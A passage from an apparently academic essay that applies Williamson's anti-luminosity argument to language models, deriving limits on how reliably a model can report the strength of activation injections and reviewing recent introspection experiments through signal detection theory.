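In the warfarin example, we assumed that a model's judgements about its own confidence are slightly blurred, so that near the 90 percent threshold the model could easily have made the same judgement in a case where it was false. Srinivasan assumes something similar about people, because our dispositions to judge rarely change abruptly. We don't need to assume this for a language model, because the blur follows from how the model computes its answers.

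### A cold morning inside a model

Injection makes it easy to build a gradual series. An experimenter can take one prompt and one direction, such as the direction for bread, and raise the injection strength from 0 to 8 in steps of 0.001. At each of the 8,000 steps, the experimenter starts a new conversation and asks the model whether the strength is at least 4, so the model can't work out the answer from its earlier replies.

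The condition "strength at least 4" has a sharp boundary, like Srinivasan's 100 units of cold, so the argument does not depend on vagueness. The condition is also about the model's internal state. Because the prompt never changes, the strength determines how far the activations at the chosen layer lie along the direction for bread, so "strength at least 4" means they lie at least a certain distance along it. The model has to learn this scale, perhaps by training on labelled injections.

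Suppose that the model always answers "yes" or "no", and write p(s) for the probability of "yes" at strength s. The argument needs one assumption:

the difference between p(s) and p(s′) ≤ L × the distance between s and s′

L is the most that the probability can change per unit of strength. If L is 0.5, raising the strength by 0.1 changes the probability of "yes" by at most 5 percentage points.

### How wide the unreliable band must be

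Let e be the error rate we are willing to tolerate, which must be below one half. Ideally, the model would say "yes" with probability at least 1 − e at every strength from 4 upwards, and with probability at most e at every strength below 4. If L is finite, this is impossible:

1. Let b be any strength of 4 or more where "yes" is reliable, so p(b) ≥ 1 − e.
2. Let a be any strength below 4 where "no" is reliable, so p(a) ≤ e.
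3. Then p(b) − p(a) ≥ 1 − 2e.
4. By the assumption, p(b) − p(a) ≤ L × (b − a).
5. Therefore b − a ≥ (1 − 2e) / L.

If the model were reliable at every strength, b could be exactly 4 and a could be arbitrarily close to 4, which step 5 rules out. So the boundary must have an unreliable band around it that is at least (1 − 2e)/L wide. If the model is never reliable on one side of the boundary, the band covers that whole side.

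Williamson's argument shows only that luminosity fails at some moment in the morning. The version for language models gives a minimum width for the range over which the failure occurs, but it shows a failure of reports rather than of knowledge.

For example, suppose the probability of "yes" follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, centred on 4 with a slope parameter of 2:

p(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2(s − 4)))

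The probability is about 2 percent at strength 2, 12 percent at 3, 50 percent at 4, 88 percent at 5 and 98 percent at 6. A logistic curve is steepest at its centre, where its slope is a quarter of the slope parameter, so L is 0.5. If we tolerate errors 5 percent of the time, the band must be at least (1 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.8 units wide. The actual band is wider, from about 2.53 to 5.47, because the curve flattens away from the centre.

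Logistic curves are a reasonable choice for the example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, injected directions for personality traits such as narcissism into Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether various statements were something it would say. Within a limited range of strengths, the probability of the answer that matched the trait followed a logistic curve. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found mostly S-shaped curves when they measured how often models' outputs displayed concepts such as joy or evil after an injection. Neither group asked models to report on the injection itself, so a curve for self-reports might look different, but the bound holds for any curve with a finite L.

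Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that if an injection covers every position in the prompt, then as its strength grows without limit, the output depends less and less on the prompt and more and more on the injected direction alone. At a high enough strength, a model would therefore give almost the same answer to "Is the strength at least 4?" as to "Is the strength below 4?", and one of those answers would be wrong. So reports can also fail when a condition holds by a very large margin, for a reason unrelated to Williamson's argument.

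### Trading missed cases for false alarms

Training or a different prompt could move the centre of the curve. If the centre moves down to 2.53, the model says "yes" with at least 95 percent probability whenever the strength is 4 or more, so it rarely misses a case. But the unreliable band then runs from 1.06 to 4, and every error in it is a false alarm. If the centre moves up to 5.47, false alarms become rare, but the model often misses cases with strengths up to 6.94. The band is 2.94 units wide in both cases.

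Results from Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a prompt can move the centre in this way. In their formula, examples in the prompt add a fixed amount to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an answer and the probability of the alternative. In the worked example, the log-odds of "yes" are 2(s − 4). If the examples add 1, the log-odds become 2(s − 3.5), which moves the centre from 4 to 3.5 but leaves the curve just as steep. If self-reports behave like this, better examples can move the unreliable band without narrowing it.

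A model that always answered "yes" would never miss a case where the strength is at least 4, but nobody would say it knew that the strength was at least 4, even when it happened to be right. So although luminosity allows false alarms, the model with its centre at 2.53 doesn't come close to luminosity just by missing few cases.

### From reports to knowledge

Someone who rejects every safety requirement on knowledge could accept the bound and still hold that the model always knows whether the strength is at least 4, because the bound isn't a claim about knowledge. We can conclude that the condition isn't luminous for the model only if we assume that the model can know things, that its answers express its beliefs, and that knowledge requires safety.

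Suppose the model in the worked example says "yes" at a strength of exactly 4. At 3.999, the probability of "yes" is only 0.05 percentage points lower, so the model would still wrongly say "yes" on almost half of all runs. Its belief at 4 is true, but the same belief is false in a very similar case, so by belief safety it isn't knowledge.

The same reasoning works wherever the curve is centred. If "yes" has a substantial probability at 4, it has almost the same probability just below 4, so a true "yes" at 4 is unsafe. If "yes" has almost no probability at 4, the model rarely believes that the condition holds there, and so rarely knows that it does. For a model, an experimenter can measure L, which quantifies how far a disposition to judge carries over from one case to the next.

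The unreliable band differs from the range in which safety rules out knowledge. Suppose only strengths within 0.2 of each other count as very similar. If the model says "yes" at 4.3, no similar case lies below 4, so its belief is safe. But it says "yes" at that strength on only about 65 percent of runs, so its reports there are unreliable. To determine where safety rules out knowledge, philosophers would first have to settle what counts as similar, whereas the width of the unreliable band depends only on the curve and the error rate we tolerate.

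### Whether transformers change smoothly

The argument needs L to be finite, and several mathematical results imply that it is for an idealized transformer. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) shows that attention, the feed-forward blocks, normalization and the addition of each layer's output to the residual stream all have a maximum rate of change, provided that the vectors entering attention are of limited size. A chain of such steps therefore has a maximum rate too. The last step turns the final vector into probabilities, and a lemma in *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* (2026) bounds how fast the probabilities can change with that vector.

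The proviso about size matters because standard attention has no single maximum rate of change that covers all possible inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. But a series that runs only from 0 to 8 keeps the activations within limits, so it has a finite L, which may depend on the length of the prompt. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a limit for attention that grows with the square root of the text's length, and reports growth closer to the fourth root on ordinary text in the early models BERT and GPT-2. If the text becomes 16 times longer, square-root growth makes the rate four times as high, while fourth-root growth only doubles it.

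These proofs show that L exists but give little idea of its size. If each of 20 layers could at most double the difference between two activations, together they could multiply it by up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Dividing by an L of that size gives an unreliable band too narrow to matter. The true rate is probably far lower, since the layers are unlikely to all amplify the same difference as much as they can, but measuring it requires an experiment.

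A weaker property, continuity, is enough to show that no model can be reliable right up to the boundary on both sides. If p(s) is continuous, it has no jumps, so it can't go from e to 1 − e without passing through the values in between. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a continuity theorem for a broad class of transformers that includes most modern language models. Their theorem is about a different kind of change, replacing a small share of the prompt's tokens while keeping the last one. But their proof requires only that the model's components are continuous, and if they are, the output must also change continuously with the strength of an injection.

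Many components are smoother than this. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) lists matrix multiplication, normalization and the formula that produces the probabilities among the real-analytic parts of a transformer. Being real-analytic is a strong form of smoothness that rules out both jumps and sharp corners. Some models do contain functions with corners, but these functions have no jumps, so they don't affect the argument.

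All these results describe a transformer that calculates with exact numbers and uses all its parts on every token. Real systems often do neither, and they don't have to sample their answers at random.

### Always choosing the likeliest answer

Under greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of zero, the software always outputs the most probable token. In the worked example, the model then says "no" at every strength below 4 and "yes" at every strength above it. At exactly 4 the two answers are equally probable, and if the software resolves ties in favour of "yes", every report is correct.

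The worked example uses a temperature of 1. Lowering it to 0.1 raises the slope parameter from 2 to 20 and L from 0.5 to 5, so the unreliable band shrinks to between about 3.85 and 4.15. At a temperature of zero, the curve becomes a jump and the bound no longer applies.

But the scores behind the answer still change smoothly. At any temperature, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 2(s − 4), which rises steadily with s and crosses zero at 4. The model therefore resembles Berker's perfect tracker, whose belief stops exactly where the coldness does while her confidence falls gradually. If we take the probabilities at temperature 1 as the model's confidence, it is 50 percent confident at 4 and 49.95 percent confident at 3.999, where the claim is false. Confidence safety implies that the model doesn't know at 4, and anyone who finds this absurd for Berker's tracker will find it absurd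 here too.

But unlike with Berker's tracker, nothing ties the model's jump to the condition's boundary. A slightly different prompt that added 0.02 to the log-odds of "yes" would move the jump from 4 to 3.99, and the model would then wrongly say "yes" at 3.995. If the experimenter could easily have used that wording, the model's true belief at 4 isn't safe, and we can show this without appealing to confidence safety. A defender of luminosity could reply that a different prompt makes the case too dissimilar to count, but that is hard to maintain when both prompts ask the same question.

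The jump can move even when the wording is identical. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts with greedy decoding in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Those figures exaggerate the effect on a one-word answer, because a single changed token early in a long output can change everything after it. But small numerical differences can change the output when the two highest scores are nearly tied, as they are at the boundary. In one set of prompts, the typical gap between those scores was about 0.00001 where the outputs first diverged and about 5.9 at comparable points where they agreed.

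Near strength 4, the scores for "yes" and "no" are almost equal, so the number format can determine the answer. Du and colleagues estimate that changing the format typically shifts a score by about 0.026. A shift of that size in the gap between "yes" and "no" would move the jump in the worked example by 0.013 units. This is tiny compared with an unreliable band of 2.94 units, so greedy decoding makes the reports much more reliable, though not right up to the boundary.

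### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model's output doesn't change perfectly smoothly. In BF16, for instance, representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so the computer stores both 303.9 and 304 as 304. If two injection strengths differed so little that every activation was stored as the same number, the model would be in the same state at both strengths and would answer with the same probabilities. If those strengths were 3.999 and 4, the model could not know that the strength was at least 4, even under the computer-science definition of knowledge, which makes everything about a local state known.

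Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for such effects by changing a model's input vectors in extremely small steps. Most steps left the model's final vector unchanged, but a few, far apart and unevenly spaced, made it jump.

These jumps are real, but they don't give the model the single clean switch that luminosity would require. The researchers chose a starting point where the two likeliest tokens were almost tied and mapped which one was likelier at each point on a very fine grid. About 16 percent of neighbouring points differed in which token was likelier, and the map contained roughly 800 separate regions. A model whose greedy answer switched back and forth like this near strength 4 would be less reliable there than one whose answer changed smoothly.

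Rounding also preserves the curve's overall slope, although it adds noise. When Islam and colleagues estimated a model's sensitivity from a single tiny change, rounding errors pushed the estimate above 900, although the theoretical maximum was about 615. When they averaged over 100 slightly different inputs, the estimate fell to near 600.

We can add jumps to the bound. Let J be the total amount by which jumps raise the probability of "yes" between a and b. Smooth change then has to account for only the rest, so:

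b − a ≥ (1 − 2e − J) / L

If rounding contributes one percentage point in the worked example, the minimum width falls from 1.8 to 1.78 units. Jumps would remove the band entirely only if they contributed at least 90 percentage points, all at the boundary.

### Routing between experts

Many large models contain a better candidate for a big jump. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A router scores every expert and selects those with the highest scores. If a tiny change in the activations makes an unselected expert's score overtake a selected one's, the layer uses a different subnetwork.

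Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the layer's output varies smoothly while the same experts stay selected, but can jump at boundaries where experts' scores tie. They also prove that if random disturbances keep accumulating, the activations will eventually cross one of these boundaries. So an injection that changes the activations a lot may well switch the selected experts one or more times.

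A switch doesn't always produce a jump, though. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) points out that the output can stay continuous if the swapped experts have almost no weight in it. Even a large jump in one layer may barely change the final answer.

A jump helps with self-reports only if it is in the right place. Suppose the router switches experts when the strength reaches 4.7, and the probability of "yes" leaps from 10 to 95 percent there. The model then responds very differently to 4.69 and 4.71, but both are above the boundary at 4. If the curve never falls, the model wrongly says "no" on at least 90 percent of runs between 4 and 4.7. A jump at 4 would help, but a small one would help only a little. A jump of 20 percentage points would reduce the minimum width of the band from 1.8 to 1.4 units.

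Training might produce a large jump at exactly 4. If the jump stayed there across all similar cases, the model would be like Srinivasan's creature whose confidence drops sharply at the point where she stops feeling cold, and the condition "strength at least 4" could be luminous for it. But other conditions, such as "strength at least 3.9" and "strength at least 4.1", would each need their own jump, and no finite network can have one for every possible threshold. Developers may also prefer to remove the jumps, since Tran Huu and colleagues report that their method for smoothing them out improves performance.

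### When the report is the state

A defender of luminosity could instead choose a condition that the report can't get wrong, such as the model saying "yes" on this run. The model's answer determines whether this condition holds, so either answer is correct, and there is no unreliable band, whatever the value of L.

This is like a man putting his hand on his head and saying "I am this tall". The answer is guaranteed to be correct, but it gives the user no information about the activations, the injection or whether the model's other answers are right. The model's report also cannot determine the strength of an injection, because the experimenter sets it before the model answers.

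The guarantee is also easy to lose. The condition that the probability of "yes" to this very question is at least 50 percent seems almost as close to the report. But if the software samples the answer, a model with a 60 percent probability of "yes" answers "no" on 40 percent of runs, and each of those answers is wrong. If the tolerated error rate is 5 percent, the reports are unreliable whenever the probability is between 5 and 95 percent. Greedy decoding removes these errors, as long as ties go to "yes".

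### Which states the argument reaches

The argument applies to any condition that depends on a quantity that can change gradually in the model, unless the model's answer changes abruptly at the condition's boundary. Such conditions include representing bread above a given strength, being more than 90 percent confident, and favouring one answer over another by a given amount.

The argument also covers some conditions that don't seem to vary by degrees, such as whether a model is representing bread or betrayal. An experimenter could inject a mixture of the two, starting with pure bread and gradually replacing it with betrayal. At some point, the model would no longer be representing mostly bread. Ordinary conversations may seldom produce such mixtures, in which case a model could still be right about the content of its state nearly every time. Luminosity would fail even then, because it is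 a claim about every possible case.

The argument doesn't apply to conditions that switch all at once and have a large effect on the answer. One example might be that a particular expert is processing the current token, if swapping that expert for another greatly changes the later activations. A model could in principle report this condition correctly right up to the boundary. Whether any model can do so is a separate question, because the model must also have learned what the change in activations means.

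Injection experiments usually test only whether the model can tell that there is an injection, which puts the boundary at zero. Suppose again that L is 0.5, and that the model says "yes" on at most 5 percent of trials without an injection. Then it can't say "yes" on 95 percent of trials until the strength reaches at least 1.8. At any lower strength, it misses more than 5 percent of injections, which is too many to count as reliable. Without a steeper curve, it can reliably detect weaker injections only if it also gives more false alarms. If it said "yes" on half of the trials without an injection, it could in principle detect injections reliably from a strength of 0.9.

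## How finely language models can tell their own states apart

In the worked example, we chose how steeply the probability of "yes" rises with injection strength. For real models, the steepness has to be measured experimentally. Since late 2025, several research groups have injected concepts at different strengths and recorded how the models' reports change.

### Noticing an injected concept

In the injection experiment described earlier, Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The injection started just before the prompt announced the trial and continued throughout the reply. Another Claude model graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, report the injection and name the concept.

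Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, passing about 20 percent of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate may not be zero, because a model with a rate of 3 percent would produce that result about one time in 20.

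Lindsey also injected the same directions while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". It did not say "yes" more often, so the injections were not simply making it more agreeable.

At low injection strengths, the model usually said it detected nothing. It succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust" injected, for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and at the highest strengths it often produced garbled text. The success rate rises with strength and then falls, so a stronger state is not always easier to report.

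The strength at which a model starts to notice an injected concept depends on the concept and the model. Claude missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, and abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest for it to detect. It noticed no random directions until they were as long as a concept's direction at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B on 500 concepts at strength 4. The model detected 242 of them on at least 32 percent of trials, averaging about 66 percent, and the other 258 less often, averaging about 9 percent. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen3-235B detects injections at lower strengths than Llama 3.1 405B.

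Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report its other internal patterns. These findings show which states Claude can report, but not how small a difference between them it can detect. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of injection experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". He adds that only the leading companies can directly test the models most likely to be able to introspect.

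### Sensitivity and bias

A smaller model failed the control that Claude passed. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026) injected directions into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a short sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They counted a detection whenever the injection raised the model's score for "yes", relative to "no", above the usual level. By this measure, the model detected up to 97 percent of injections.

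But the injections raised the score for "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the earliest layer and the highest strength, the score rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999. The injections pushed the model towards "yes" whatever the question was. The model would usually still have answered "no", because without an injection "no" scored 3.96 higher than "yes" on average, which is more than the 3.19 rise.

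Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well a subject can tell two situations apart from how willing the subject is to say "yes". It assumes that each trial gives the subject some amount of evidence, which varies randomly around an average. An injection raises the average. The subject says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the random variation:

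d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the subject says "yes" when there is an injection, and the false-alarm rate is how often the subject says "yes" when there isn't. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. To catch 95 percent of injections with 5 percent false alarms, a model therefore needs a sensitivity of:

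d′ = 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29

A common measure of the criterion is:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The criterion is zero when misses and false alarms are equally common, and positive when the subject is biased towards answering "no". In the last section's worked example, moving the centre of the curve changes the criterion, and making the curve steeper raises the sensitivity.

Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a model which always reports a change catches every change but has a sensitivity of zero, because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma3-27B also had a sensitivity near zero. It reported an injected thought on about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42 percent of trials without one.

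Claude's results show the opposite bias. If Claude Opus 4.1's true false-alarm rate is 1 percent, its 20 percent hit rate gives a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 1.6. At the same sensitivity, a looser criterion with 5 percent false alarms would let it detect about 43 percent of injections. These figures probably understate its ability to notice an injection, since a reply also had to name the concept to count as a hit.

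Rare false alarms make sensitivity hard to estimate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 percent of injections at strength 2, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations that is linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose to 7.3 percent. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8. If the true false-alarm rate before the change was 0.1 percent, sensitivity was also about 1.8 then, and the model had only become more willing to say "yes". If the rate was 1 percent, sensitivity was about 1.1, and the model had become better at telling whether there was an injection. Telling which is right would require many more trials without an injection.

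### Comparing two injections

Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a test in which a general shift towards "yes" would not improve its score. They injected the same direction into two sentences at different strengths, and the model had to say which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths, asked again, and corrected for any general preference for the first or second sentence, so guessing would be right half the time.

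The model did best when the injections were in the first few layers. At layer 3, it was right 83 percent of the time when the two strengths were 3 and 7, and 73 percent when they were 2 and 6. It did worse with the pair 3 and 5 than with 3 and 7.

Even when the injection strengths were 3 and 7, the model confused them about one time in six, which is direct evidence that it has a limited ability to tell its states apart. This matters for Williamson's argument, which relies on neighbouring states that are too alike for the subject to distinguish. A comparison tests how different two states of the same kind must be before the model can reliably tell which is which, while a yes-or-no test shows only whether it notices an injection at all.

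We can convert these results into sensitivities. A comparison involves random variation in both sentences, so signal detection theory predicts that the proportion of correct answers depends on d′ divided by the square root of 2:

z(proportion correct) = d′ / √2

An accuracy of 83 percent then corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.35, and 73 percent to about 0.87. An accuracy of 99 percent would require a sensitivity of 3.29.

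If sensitivity grew in proportion to the difference in strength, the model would need a difference of about 10 to 15 units to reach a sensitivity of 3.29. With a difference of 0.1, it would be right about 51 percent of the time. These estimates are rough, because the model was less accurate with strengths of 2 and 6 than with 3 and 7, although both pairs differ by 4. The ratio between the strengths can't explain the results either, since it is higher for 2 and 6 (3) than for 3 and 7 (about 2.3).

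A comparison is also easier than the judgement that luminosity requires, because the model only has to rank two injections. To tell whether a single injection is above strength 5, it would also need to have learned where 5 lies on the scale. Even if it had learned this perfectly and used the best possible criterion, a model with a sensitivity of 1.35 would misclassify about a quarter of the injections in an even mixture of strengths 3 and 7.

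In another test, the model read ten sentences and had to identify which one had an injection. It was right 88 percent of the time with injections of strength 5 at layer 2, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For a few concepts, it was right every time. So a model can be good at finding an unusual state among normal ones but poor at judging how strong that state is.

Both abilities disappeared when the injections came later in the network. In the comparison test, accuracy for injections at layers 15 to 30 averaged 47 percent, no better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues' explanation is that a late injection, such as one at layer 20, leaves the model too few layers to turn it into an answer. In a five-sentence version of the test with an injection at layer 2, they used the model's intermediate activations to track which answer it was heading towards. That answer was right 28 percent of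 the time at layer 4, 60 percent by layer 12 and 72 percent by layer 20, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Over the same layers, the injection's effect on the activations faded.

This limit doesn't hold in every experiment. Lindsey got the best results from Claude by injecting about two thirds of the way through the network. One difference is that Lindsey's injections continued while the model was answering. The injections into Llama affected only the sentences, so any information about the injections had to reach the later token where the model gave its answer.

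Larger models do better at comparing the strengths of injections, at least under good conditions. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested six models with 1,000 directions. With abstract concepts, the three Gemma 4 models were right about 85, 90 and 95 percent of the time, in order of size, while the smallest Llama model did no better than guessing. These results use the best combination of layer and strength for each model. Averaged over many layers and three pairs of strengths, the largest Llama model was right only 44 percent of the time, even though one injection in each pair was five times as strong as the other.

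Hahami, Sinha and Jain then trained the Llama models to find the sentence with an injection. The smallest model's average accuracy on that task rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. In one version of the training, its accuracy at comparing injection strengths rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent. That is still about chance, though they present the rise as evidence that the training carries over to a new task. The trained model did reach 100 percent with its best combination of layer and strengths.

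### How strong an injection has to be

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) gives a formula for predicting how easy an injection is to detect. Activations vary from prompt to prompt even without an injection, and they vary more along some directions than others. The formula predicts that an injection of a given size is harder to detect along a direction where activations already vary a lot, because it is easier to mistake for ordinary variation.

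Suppose that the normal variation follows a bell curve in every direction. The best possible detector then has a sensitivity of:

d′ = strength × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the injected direction, and Σ is a table of numbers, called a covariance matrix, that records how much the activations vary and how their variations are related. If the activations were a single number, the formula would reduce to:

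d′ = strength × length of v ÷ standard deviation of the activation

For example, if v has length 3 and the activation normally varies with a standard deviation of 2, each unit of injection strength adds 1.5 to the sensitivity. Catching 95 percent of injections with a 5 percent false alarm rate then requires a strength of 3.29/1.5, or about 2.2. If the standard deviation were 1, the required strength would be about 1.1.

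The formula also predicts a threshold, with detection rising quickly over a fairly narrow range of injection strengths even though sensitivity rises steadily. With a standard deviation of 2 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector would catch about 19 percent of injections at strength 0.5, 44 percent at strength 1, 91 percent at strength 2 and nearly all of them at strength 4.

The formula describes a detector that is given the direction to look for and what the activations would have been without the injection. A language model has to learn both, so the formula sets a limit on what can be read from the activations, which models may not reach.

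Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, the models detected at most 8 percent of injections. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent and named the concept on 71.2 percent of trials. None of the seven reported an injection when there wasn't one. But training helped some models much less, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 percent.

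The trained version of Gemma 2 9B had a clear threshold. It detected no injections at strength 0.5, 56 percent at strength 1 and 94 percent at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider this consistent with their formula, but the rise is steeper than the formula allows. If the formula's curve passed through 56 and 94 percent, it would also give about 29 percent detection at strength 0.5 and 10 percent false alarms, but the model detected nothing at that strength and had no false alarms. Averaging over many concepts can't explain the difference, because concepts with different thresholds would flatten the overall curve.

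A steep rise in detection as injections get stronger narrows the range of strengths at which the model is unreliable, but does not eliminate it. At strength 1, the trained model missed 44 percent of injections, although its training included injections half as strong.

The direction matters as much as the strength, as the formula implies. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed directions for the same concepts by several other methods and gave them all the same length. The trained model detected at least 64 percent of the injections when the new directions pointed roughly the same way as those from training, but 1 percent when the directions came from a method that picks out where the activations vary most. It also ignored random directions, as it was trained to do. The model had therefore learned to recognize one family of disturbances, and its high detection rate is little evidence of how well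 it would notice others.

The training reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the trained changes at 90 percent of their full size raised accuracy to 33.2 percent and kept detection at 100 percent in one test.

### Confidence and errors

A model that can't always tell which side of a boundary it is on might still detect when it is likely to be wrong. If its confidence dropped near the boundary, a user could ignore its answers there and rely on the rest.

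Signal detection theory separates the task of answering a question, such as whether there was an injection, from the task of judging whether that answer is right. Calibration isn't enough for the second task. A model that is right on 70 percent of questions and whose stated confidence is always 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

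One drawback of the AUROC is that it also depends on how easy the first task is. When two situations are easy to tell apart, most right answers rest on strong evidence, so confidence separates right from wrong more easily. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which compares the real subject with an ideal one whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity the ideal subject would need to produce the real subject's pattern of confidence. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, its confidence fails to reflect much of the evidence behind its answers. If the two are equal, its confidence reflects all of that evidence.

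In a review of earlier work, Ferrara notes that models can partly judge whether their answers are correct, and that the calibration of their stated confidence varies. In his own experiments, he altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. None answered better than chance. In 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, the AUROC for telling altered trials from unaltered ones was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

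However, a simple formula that Ferrara fitted could identify altered trials from the activations alone, with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. In deeper layers, the formula made no errors on the trials he had set aside for testing. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that he trained to report such changes was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones. These results are compatible with what Hahami and colleagues found in Llama, because Ferrara altered layers 8 to 31, and Llama's ability to compare injections had disappeared by about layer 10.

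The untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, so it was right on every unaltered trial and wrong on every altered one. Its answers showed zero sensitivity, but it was less confident when it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.647. If confidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a separation of about half a standard deviation. That is far below 3.29, but it shows that a model can have some sensitivity even when it always gives the same answer. In a smaller preliminary run of 24 pairs, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether anything had changed.

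*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Researchers could read the strength of the evidence for a clinical claim from the models' activations, but not from the grades the models gave when asked. A doctor who relied on those grades would therefore miss information present in the activations.

### Rating a state on a scale

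Some researchers ask models to describe or rate how they feel instead of answering yes or no. This could suit states that vary by degree, since a model near a boundary can give an intermediate answer, but it works only for some states.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested pain, the standard example of a luminous condition, by injecting a direction for pain into a model and keeping it active while the model answered a question about its state. At moderate strength, the model rarely mentioned pain, although injections of sadness and fear left some trace in its answers. At higher strength, the injection changed the style of everything the model wrote, so its answers no longer showed whether it was reporting a state. At that strength, the Qwen models mostly described sadness. These results don't show that pain isn't luminous, because a direction that researchers label "pain" may not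 be anything like pain.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. They had eight models hold 100 conversations each, and after every turn asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9. They compared each rating with a score for the same state computed from the model's activations. To check the scores, they shifted the activations in the direction corresponding to each state, and another model usually detected the expected change in the replies.

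The ratings reflected little of the model's state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, that state accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in the ratings on average. The state after the question accounted for 13.6 percent. Asking the question had changed the state, typically by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the model's last reply changed it just as much. A model's rating may therefore be partly accurate about its state when it answers, but the user may learn very little from it about the earlier state they wanted to know about.

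The models used the relevant activations to some extent. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations in opposite directions, the average ratings moved in the expected direction, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But the ratings didn't reliably distinguish one state from another. The rating was more closely related to its intended state than to any other in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating, for example, followed its interest score far more closely than its happiness score.

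## Whether correct self-reports show access to internal states

Williamson's argument assumes a subject who knows her own state in clear cases. The woman in his example knows at dawn that she feels cold, and the gradual series shows only that at some later point she feels cold without knowing it. A language model might lack even the knowledge she has at dawn. Its states would still not be luminous, but we wouldn't need Williamson's argument to show this, just as we don't need a gradual series to show that someone in a windowless room can fail to know that it is raining.

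A model's reports about its own states can fail in three ways. First, the model may miss a state that only just holds. Williamson's argument predicts only this failure, which should become rare as the state moves further inside the boundary where it stops holding. Second, the model may deny a state that its activations register. This can persist however far inside the boundary the state is, and a different prompt may remove it. Third, the model may base its answer on something other than the state, such as clues in the text, in which case even a correct answer shows no access. An answer based on such clues will stay the same if an experimenter changes the state but not the text.

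### Answers that an outsider could give

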